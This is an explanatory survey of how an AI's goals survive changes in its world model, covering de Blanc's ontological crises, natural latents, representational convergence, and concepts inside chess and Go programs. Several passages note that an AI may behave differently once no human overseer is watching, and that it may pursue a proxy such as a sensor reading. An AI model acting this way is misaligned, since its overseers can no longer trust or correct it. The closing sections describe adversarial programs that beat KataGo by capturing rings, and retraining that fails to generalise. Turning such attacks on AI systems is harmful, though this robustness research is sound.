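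Arbital suggests restricting the agent's hypotheses to a language that people know how to search. A program could then look for whatever fits a description of diamond's structure, and repeat the search each time the agent's model changed. In the suggested description, a carbon atom has six of one component near six of a second and six of a third, and shares some of the first with four similar atoms around it. These components are evidently electrons, protons and neutrons, so the description excludes carbon-14, although the entry treats that case as an open question. The program could ask its programmers about doubtful matches, but it would also have to find the programmers in its new model.

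### De Blanc's translation between models

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc had already worked out an explicit rule for a much simpler kind of agent. He calls it an ontological crisis when an agent replaces its ontology and its original goal may have no clear meaning in the new one.

His agents use finite-state models, which have a limited number of states that the agent cannot observe directly. For each action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the probability of each next state given the current one. A second table, $A$, gives the probability of each sensation given the state reached. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

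The agent's goal is a utility function on the old states. To extend it to the new states, de Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities, so the programmers need to understand only the old model. He also uses a map in the other direction, called $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be an exact inverse.

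With good maps, each model can stand in for the other. Suppose the agent takes a new state, translates it into the old model, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates that result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensations. De Blanc measures any mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

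$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ the approximation. The divergence is zero if they are identical and infinite if $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. For whole tables, he adds up the divergences of the columns, each of which is one distribution. He then chooses the two maps that minimise the total:

$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) \right] + D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi) + D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

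The terms in square brackets compare movements, and the last two compare sensations. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, but this conflicts with his explanation in words and with the sizes of the tables.)

### The corridor with an extra place

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past either end, it stays where it is. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so place 4 has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

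If the agent simply kept the number, it would stop at the fourth place, one step short of the end. De Blanc considers this conceivable but thinks the right end is the most plausible answer. His program searched ten times from random starting points, and its best result for $\phi$ was as follows:

| Place in the new model | Counterpart in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | place 1 | 0 |
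| 2 | place 2 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | place 2 (probability 0.503) or place 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | place 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | place 4 | 1 |

Under the map, the new right end corresponds only to the old right end, so it has utility 1. The middle has utility 0.503 × 0 + 0.496 × 0 = 0. The agent therefore walks to the end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

The agent's sensations determine where the map sends the two ends. If the map sent new place 5 to old place 3, the old model would predict that the agent senses neither end. The new model predicts with certainty that the agent senses the right end, so the divergence would be infinite. The sensations give less information about the middle, and the map divides it almost evenly between two old places.

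No map between the models could be perfect, because the old one has four places and the new one has five. In the new model, an agent that moves right from the middle is certain to reach place 4. Predicting the same move by way of the old model gives place 4 a probability of only 0.36, with 0.50 for the right end and 0.14 for staying in the middle. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true of the ends, but the middle comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and each of its neighbours is more likely.

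The corridor is an easy case, since the agent can sense whether it has reached its goal. Suppose instead that places further right were steadily better, so the four old places had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The same map would give the five new places utilities of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, making the two middle steps worth half as much as the outer ones. Equal steps of 0.75 would be at least as faithful to the original goal. The method chooses the map that predicts best, and that map also determines how much each place is worth. The method would probably treat carbon-14 the same way. If carbon-14 and ordinary carbon behaved almost identically in the agent's experiments, both would map to the old "carbon", and diamond made from either would count in full.

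De Blanc called his method ad hoc and hoped it would be a starting point for further work. His search used hill-climbing, which makes small changes to the maps and keeps those that reduce the total. It found several local optima, results that no small change can improve even though better ones may exist. The method takes too much computation for large models and does not cover continuous models or agents whose sensors or motors change. It requires a full list of states for both models, which nobody has for a large neural network. It always selects some map, even if nothing in the new model corresponds to the old goal, whereas later work on natural latents addresses when a faithful translation exists.

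### Later proposals

The blog post *Extension & Universality* (2015) proposes a condition for changes of ontology and pairs it with a map chosen by the same kind of divergence. If the old concepts work well, new ones should extend the agent's knowledge without invalidating what it already knows. For instance, discovering that physics works differently at very small scales should leave classical mechanics intact at moderate ones.

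Economists have an exact rule for how beliefs should change when people discover a possibility they had never conceived of. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) explains that this rule, Karni and Vierø's "reverse Bayesianism" (2013), keeps the relative likelihoods of familiar things fixed. Someone who thinks red birds are twice as common as blue ones, and then sees their first green one, should still think red birds are twice as common as blue. These theories offer less guidance about goals. According to *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), one of their key axioms is that preferences about risk do not change with awareness. This is reasonable when new possibilities are added to the old ones, but the diamond agent has discovered that its old kind of carbon does not exist.

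In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel try to state an agent's goals in terms that stay valid whatever it discovers about physics. The agent's hypotheses may differ completely about what the physical world consists of. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the universe runs under each hypothesis, and the agent's goal depends only on those computations and their results. The theory counts a great many things as running a computation. In an example from *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2025), arranging 63 items in a seven-by-nine grid is enough to compute 7 × 9.

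This approach avoids the crisis by treating computations as the correct ontology. Designers would still have to translate "diamond" into computations, and the result might surprise them. A computation counts the same wherever it runs, so a perfect simulation of a diamond would seem to be as valuable as a real one. AIXI-atomic, by contrast, gives simulated diamonds no value.

The original theory also required that running more computations could never make things worse. This made the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome, although people can imagine worse ones. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* removes this requirement by changing the bridge transform. It also points out that all such agents have goals about the same set of computations, so there is an exact definition of what it means for two of them to have the same goal.

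## Temperature and the conditions for translating a concept

De Blanc's method produces a map whether or not a faithful translation exists. A more basic question is when one must exist, regardless of the other agent's model. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks one exists for most human concepts, based on what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis.

The first part of the hypothesis is that a short summary of a system usually contains everything needed to predict its effects far away. For example, an astronomer predicting the Earth's orbit needs the sun's mass and position, but can ignore the churning of its gas. The second part is that ordinary human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, will come to use roughly the same concepts. If this is right, people who describe an AI's aim in human terms are at least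 choosing among things the AI is likely to represent.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out which concepts are sure to translate. One of their main examples is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a closed container. Temperature is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that a model posits to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Here the observations are the positions and speeds of the molecules. Divide the gas into chunks that are small compared with the container but still hold vast numbers of molecules. Temperature then has two properties, at least very nearly:

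- **Mediation:** the chunks are independent given the temperature. Anyone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one chunk by examining another chunk some distance away.
- **Redundancy:** each chunk alone reveals the temperature.

For two chunks $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a latent variable $\Lambda$, the conditions are

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

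where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the rules for reading the variable off each chunk. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

Many variables meet only one of the two conditions. The color of a bicycle is redundant across the small patches of a photograph that show its frame, but it does not mediate between them, because the patches also share other things, such as the direction of the light. A complete list of the molecules in the first chunk of gas does mediate, because someone who has the list can learn nothing more about the first chunk from the second. It is not redundant, because the list cannot be worked out from the second chunk.

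### Why temperature translates

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the gas. Alice's model uses temperature. Bob's can use any latent variable, so long as it fully explains what the two chunks have in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's variable must determine Alice's, so anyone who knew its value could calculate the temperature, even if Bob had never thought about temperature.

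Bob's variable must determine the temperature. If it didn't, the gas might, for some value of the variable, be equally likely to be hot or cold. Given that value, the chunks would be independent, like two coin tosses, so half the time one would be hot and the other cold. That can't happen, because both chunks always indicate the same temperature.

Alice has this guarantee for every possible Bob only if each chunk reveals her variable. Suppose her variable mediates but the second chunk does not reveal it, as with the list of molecules in the first chunk. Bob could then use the second chunk itself as his latent variable. This is an odd choice, but it mediates, because once Bob knows everything about the second chunk, he can learn nothing more about it from the first. Alice's list cannot be calculated from Bob's variable.

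If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same chunks, each person's latent determines the other's, so translation works in both directions. Models with identical predictions can differ greatly in their internal structure, as Quine argued, but where a natural latent exists, every model of this kind contains it in some form.

### Two batches of coin flips

Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for error. They measure the error in bits of uncertainty, where a fair coin toss has one bit.

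In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and she starts out treating every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The majority result is nearly redundant, because both batches almost always have the same majority.

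They disagree only when the coin is close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips measures the bias to within about 0.03, so the doubtful coins are those whose chance of heads lies between about 0.47 and 0.53. These make up 6 percent of the possibilities, and for them the majority is uncertain by about one bit, which gives an average of roughly 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. According to the theorem, the uncertainty about the majority that remains for someone who knows the bias is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error:

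$$0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

Someone who didn't know the bias would be uncertain by a full bit, so the bias determines the majority almost completely.

The translation does not work in reverse. A majority of heads could come from a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time or one that does so 99 percent of the time, so nobody can recover the bias from the majority alone. An agent that thinks only in majorities has a coarser concept than Carol's, though the two would agree on which side nearly every coin favors.

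### What the two agents must already share

The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the two parts, including the probabilities of events that nobody has seen yet. This is a much stronger condition than having agreed so far, and networks with equal test scores may not meet it. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared 20 pairs of networks whose training histories differed. The two sides averaged 98.6 and 98.5 percent accuracy, but the paired networks gave different answers in 2.7 percent of cases, and their internal representations remained measurably different.

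The agents must also divide the world into the same parts. Suppose Alice divides the photograph of the bicycle into patches, while Bob divides it into its red, green and blue components. Each of Alice's patches reveals the bicycle's color, but Bob's red component does not, because a red bicycle and a white one both look bright in it. Color is redundant across Alice's parts but not across Bob's, so the theorem does not guarantee that they can translate the concept of color. Like Quine's linguist, agents who agree on the parts still have to work out which parts of the world each other's words refer to, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge.

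Many sets of observations have no natural latent. Intelligence may be such a case. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists often explain this by a general ability. But a single test reveals that ability only roughly, so redundancy fails. Two long sets of tests, each covering memory, language and spatial reasoning, would come closer to satisfying it. However, each set would reveal a profile of several abilities, and two minds could agree about everyone's profile but weigh the abilities differently, as in the example of the maze and the puzzle.

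### Concepts that an agent contains but does not use

The theorem shows that someone could calculate the temperature from Bob's variable, but not that Bob ever does so or that his plans depend on the result. In a discussion of his 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes an extreme case, an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model includes simulated people, so in a sense it contains their concepts, but the AI doesn't use those concepts to think. It could hold a conversation by working out which sounds from its speaker would lead to the outcome it pursues, and pass an exam by simulating the person who marks it.

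No real computer could run such a model. Replying to another essay, *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth argues that capable systems will use natural abstractions because these require far less computing power or data. An accurate system that avoided them might need exponentially more. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to use some summaries of the world, but it doesn't prove that any particular human concept will be among them.

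A commenter asked why the difference matters if the quantum-field AI performs as well as one that understands people. Wentworth answered that it performs well at the goal as the AI represents it. If its owners told it to improve a company in a way they would accept after long thought, its version of "company" or "accept" might differ greatly from theirs in unfamiliar situations. Another participant pointed out that while a human overseer is present, the AI can predict what that person will say. When nobody is there, it has to rely on a learned stand-in for human approval, which training may never have tested without a human around.

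Suppose a heating system has learned to keep a room at 20 degrees, and engineers can calculate the room's temperature from the system's internal states. The system may still be aiming for a reading of 20 on the sensor by the door rather than a warm room. While the air is well mixed, both aims lead to the same behavior. But if someone puts a hot lamp beside the sensor, a system aiming for the reading will let the room go cold. An observer who thought it aimed to keep the room warm would be right that it represented the room's temperature but wrong about its aim. Redundancy makes a concept easy to share, but it also makes the concept hard to tell apart from its stand-ins, because any one part can ordinarily stand in for the whole.

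### How alike are the representations of different networks?

Whether real networks arrive at the same concepts is an empirical question. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training goals and different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this comparison, images and text are the shadows, and networks recover the reality behind them. The paper suggests three causes: few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks favor simple solutions.

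They first compared 78 vision networks and found that the more competent ones represented images in ways more similar to one another. Then they compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision network represented as most similar, and they did the same for its caption with the language model. An image's score is the share of its ten neighbors whose captions are also among its caption's ten neighbors, so a photograph with two such neighbors scores 0.2.

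Unrelated representations would score about 0.01 by chance. Better language models generally scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this shows poor agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the size of a network distorts many such comparisons. On some measures, a network that describes each input with more numbers gets a higher score even when the data are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky one. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the data so that captions no longer went with their images and repeated the whole analysis many times. They took the score $\tau$ that only about 5 percent of shuffled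 runs exceeded as the new zero, and rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

If shuffled data reached 0.6 and the real data 0.7, for example, the corrected score would be 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. One common measure, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two networks arrange all the inputs overall. Its scores correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after. For the nearest-neighbor measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that better networks increasingly agree about which things are close together but not about how far apart they are. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the original hypothesis,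 in its idealized mathematical form, implies agreement about distances, which the nearest-neighbor measure does not test.

Even the agreement about neighbors is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that with only 1,024 images to choose from, two networks may pick the same neighbor because nothing closer is available. With 15 million images and captions, a vision network might match a photograph of a car with other cars in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption with others about the same make. For one pair of networks, the agreement score fell from 0.135 with the small set to 0.008 with the large one. Pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on larger sets. When the researchers counted the nearest 1 percent of items as neighbors, agreement between vision and language stayed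 steady as the set grew.

So the two kinds of network largely agree about what is a car, but less about which cars are most alike. This may be enough for conversation, but it could be too little for an AI that optimizes, because the best car by some standard is often unusual, and fine distinctions determine which car the AI picks.

### Convergence on human data

The networks in these comparisons learned from material that people made. Photographers choose scenes that interest them, cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see, and writers describe the world in human concepts. The networks could therefore agree because they all learned a human view of the world, rather than because the world has only one good description. Koepke and colleagues say they would expect overlapping internet data to produce the broad agreement about categories.

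Shared design may also make models look similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had a CKA similarity score of 0.864 with one another, while trained ones scored lower, at 0.612. Untrained models have learned no concepts, so a high CKA score is poor evidence that models share concepts.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which supports convergence, replies that vision networks and language models directly share little training data. But it concedes that separating shared data from the shared structure of the world "remains an open question".

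Scientific data provide a better test because, unlike photographs, they aren't framed to look interesting. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Models that read molecules as strings of characters represented them in partly the same way as models that use the positions of atoms in space. This agreement was stronger than any that Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language. The better a model predicted the energy of materials, the more its representations resembled those of the best model.

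This answers part of the objection, but people still chose which substances to include, and the training data affected the representations more than the model's design did. For structures very different from their training data, nearly all the models produced representations that carried little information. This made the models look more alike on some measures, because they had all lost the same distinctions.

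*The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of models on galaxies. Larger models generally encoded more about a galaxy's mass, its distance and how fast it forms stars. Models that encoded more of this information also agreed more about which galaxies were most similar, even when comparing representations of images with those of spectra, but they did not agree more about the overall arrangement of the galaxies. However, only two of the families had specialized in astronomical data, and most of the others had learned from everyday images. The study therefore shows that shared representations can extend to unfamiliar data, but not that they would arise without human data.

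For current language models, the cause of the agreement may not matter much, because a system that learns from people can acquire their concepts in either case. It matters more for systems that learn mainly from simulations, experiments or games against themselves. If agreement depends on human data, it could disappear in those systems without any drop in performance.

### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

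In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI risk to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky had written that an advanced AI would not think in human concepts and would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth argues that if this is true, nearly every technical plan for making AI safe fails. An AI could not follow instructions reliably if its ontology had no faithful translation of them. Even an AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own version of "human", and might replace people with something that fitted that version but needed fewer resources. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10 to 20 percent, and thinks the technical plans have a chance if human concepts do translate.

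Yudkowsky's reply is less sweeping than the sentence Wentworth quotes. Yudkowsky would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, since electrons are part of the environment that any good predictor has to model. He expects larger differences in concepts about what one can do with things, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. One of his examples is "easy to understand", which depends on who is trying to understand, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to human effort. He thinks human values are heavily reflective, and so is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

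Yudkowsky also suspects that most of the disagreement is about whether machine learning can reliably direct an AI toward a chosen goal, even when its ontology contains a good counterpart of that goal. Wentworth answers that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. Neither thinks a shared concept would be enough to give an AI the intended goal, so they are closer on this point than the essay's title suggests.

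### Which concepts are likely to differ

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds converge on the same abstractions only if they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. Its example is a game on a six-by-six grid of squares, each black or white. One program scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half. Another scores points for a white border and a black middle. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably represent the grid as two halves and the second as a border and a middle, although they see the same grid and can make the same moves.

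Wentworth replies that it would count against the hypothesis if capable, general-purpose systems with different goals failed to converge. Narrow or weak systems may use only some of the natural abstractions. A commenter added that if the two programs played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. This is plausible, and many AI systems share a world with people. But a program that learned to represent the border to predict its opponent would still have the goal of filling the top half.

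Redundancy helps explain why concepts of everyday objects are the most likely to match. Most glimpses of a dog are enough to identify it as one, much as each chunk of gas reveals the temperature, so many different learners can find the category. Task-specific concepts are less likely to match. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a pawn, which nobody would distinguish from other bits of wood without the game of chess. An advanced AI will probably invent many such concepts for tasks that people have never attempted.

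Yudkowsky expects an AI to recognize electrons, while *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* expects its physics to become alien. Both could be right, though they seem to disagree about scientific concepts. According to Wentworth and Lorell, if an old theory used a natural latent to predict two parts of the world correctly, any new theory that fully explains the connection between those parts must still determine that latent. An AI with better physics could therefore have everything needed to calculate where the electrons are, yet think in other terms.

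Reflective concepts are harder to classify. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argued that an AI needs a good representation of human values to predict what people will do, just as a teacher who knows the right answer can better predict students' mistakes. Researchers might then find that representation inside the AI and use it. But the commenter saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble those it represents.

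## Chess and Go programs: new concepts and near-copies of ours

If networks agree with one another mainly because they all learned from human material, a program that learned without any should have different concepts. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, is a good test because it starts with only the rules of a game and improves by playing against itself. It became far stronger at chess than any human. It combines a neural network, which rates the possible moves and estimates who will win, with a search that uses the network to explore many lines of play before choosing a move.

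### Human concepts in self-taught programs

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network. They took positions from human games, calculated the value of each concept in every position, and trained probes to read those values from the network's activity. The concepts ranged from simple facts, such as whether a player is in check, to scores for features such as king safety. The probes recovered many of the concepts with high but imperfect accuracy, although AlphaZero had not been trained on human games. The relative values it gave to the pieces also came close to those beginners learn.

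The match was looser for some concepts. Stockfish, a conventional chess program, scores threats by a rule that people wrote. As AlphaZero improved, the researchers could predict this score from its internal activity more accurately at first, but less accurately later. Most of the patterns they extracted from the later layers remain unexplained. All the test positions came from human games, so the probes could not show whether the match extends to positions that only AlphaZero reaches.

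*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with a similar design. The researchers broke its network's activity down into simpler features and wrote a rule for what each feature seemed to detect. They measured precision, the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall, the share of cases fitting the rule that activated the feature. A feature for the opponent's knights scored 100 percent on both. A feature for squares where the opposing queen threatens immediate checkmate had a precision of 67 percent and a recall of 10 percent. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to the network splitting one human concept among several narrower features. If so, the network may cover the whole concept even though no single feature matches it.

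Even if a network's concept matched ours perfectly, that would not show that the network acts on it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move Leela's network would rank first if its calculation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the last. The network still represented the moves that would follow the winning move, much as it does in puzzles it solves. But its last layers favored safe play, and it usually replaced a sacrifice or a check with a quiet move. When the researchers made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. In these puzzles, anyone who found the winning line inside the network and expected the network to play it would have been wrong. The full program can still find the right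 move if it searches for long enough.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, surprised both the Go champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with the 37th move of its second game against him. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, cite the move as an example of knowledge that a machine has and people lack. They developed a method for finding more such knowledge in AlphaZero's chess.

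They represent a concept as a vector $v$, a list of weights with one for each unit in a layer of the network. Multiplying each unit's activity by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. AlphaZero's search provides the line of play it chose and other lines it considered but rated lower. The method looks for weights that score the chosen line at least as high as a rejected one at every step:

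$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^+$ is the layer's activity at step $t$ of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ is its activity at the same step of the rejected line. $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Minimizing it makes the vector sparse, so most weights are zero and the concept depends on few units. A vector of zeros satisfies the condition as written, so a search must also require some margin. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

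Suppose a layer has three units, whose activity is (3, 1, 5) and then (4, 2, 5) along the chosen line, and (3, 2, 1) and then (5, 2, 2) along the rejected one. The weights (0, 0, 1) work, because the chosen line scores 5 and 5 while the rejected line scores 1 and 2. The weights (1, 0, 0) fail at the second step, where the chosen line scores 4 and the rejected line scores 5. Finding the weights is a convex optimization problem, so any solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall, which was not guaranteed in De Blanc's search for maps between models.

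Schut and colleagues started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, because these positions were likely to involve concepts it had learned late. They then ran two tests on the candidate vectors.

They first tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. When they instead trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, it learned the concept more slowly. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

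The second test was whether the concept was absent from human games. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activity patterns for each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed its vector more accurately than those from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both tests. The second test depends on which positions grandmasters reach, so an idea they know but seldom get to play could pass as new.

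### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

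| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent).

In one puzzle, White has to develop a bishop, and the grandmaster chose e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king. Several moves later, AlphaZero's line gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points of material for six on the usual scale. White stands better after this trade because the pawn has advanced, and would otherwise be losing. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards, and described one of AlphaZero's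 ideas as "not natural".

### How much four players can show

All four players improved, though one solved only one more puzzle than before. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, but such a mixture of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is still unlikely to be chance, but the evidence for it is weaker than it would be if the standard error were 0.12. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

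It is also somewhat unclear what the players learned. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster might simply look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They could have tested it by teaching some players with solutions from unrelated concepts, much as they had trained the student network on random positions. A player might also learn to predict AlphaZero's move without understanding what the puzzles have in common, which the researchers say is not immediately clear.

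The grandmasters also saw only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero had managed to learn from examples, so their success is weak evidence about AlphaZero's concepts in general. Many of the vectors in the other 97.6 percent may have represented familiar ideas or fitted only a single position, so we can't conclude that those are beyond human reach either. The study supports a narrower claim, that the world's best players can probably learn at least some unfamiliar machine concepts.

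In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension, or how strongly the fates of different areas of the board depend on one another, in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension began to rise after 2008, when Go programs were improving but still weak, and peaked in the years after AlphaGo's victory. Since 2016, professionals have played at a level of tension close to that of the program Leela Zero. This suggests that people can adopt a machine's style of play, but matching it on one statistic does not show that they share its concepts. Professionals also still make more mistakes as fights accumulate on the board, while the strongest programs' error rates seem to stay low.

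### When a Go group is alive

Go also has the clearest example of a machine concept that nearly matches a human one. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures the whole group by occupying its last liberty.

In Go, a group of stones is alive if the opponent cannot capture it when its owner plays correctly. The standard way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent may not place a stone where it would have no liberties (adjacent empty points), unless doing so captures something. A stone played in one eye captures nothing, because the group still has the other eye as a liberty, so the opponent can never fill either one. Players learn this early, and it applies to groups of any shape. The rules determine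 exactly which groups can live, even when nobody has worked out the answer.

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and learns mainly from games against itself, as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring in time, and the adversary captured it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

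Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go, but it won 97 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 search visits per move. Visits are roughly the number of positions the search examines, and 4,096 are enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The adversary won 72 percent of games at 10 million visits, when a move can take more than an hour on a good home computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and won over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert could win even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would be practically certain to beat anyone.

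### What retraining fixed

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with rings. The original adversary then nearly stopped winning, but after further training it found a different version of the attack and won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions that had trained on more of these positions. They also tried two defenses of their own. One consisted of nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. The other was a new Go program with a different kind of network, a transformer. In each case, an adversary trained against that version still won many games by capturing a ring:

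| Version under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no training on rings | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
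| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

Retraining helped KataGo against attacks it had already been trained on. In each of the nine rounds, the new version learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95 percent of the time. Retraining also made new attacks more difficult. A fresh adversary won 81 percent of games against the final version at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. However, the defenses did not carry over well from one ring to the next. The new attacks varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a person who knows what a living group is.

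KataGo therefore seems to have learned about particular rings rather than correcting its general rule for judging whether a group is alive. Its developer had suggested that the network uses a local rule, which works outward from each stone to its neighbors and fails on some large groups. To take a made-up example, suppose each stone passes a running count of liberties to the next. In a line of stones, the count ends at the last stone, but in a ring it returns to the first stone and keeps adding the same few liberties, so the group looks safe.

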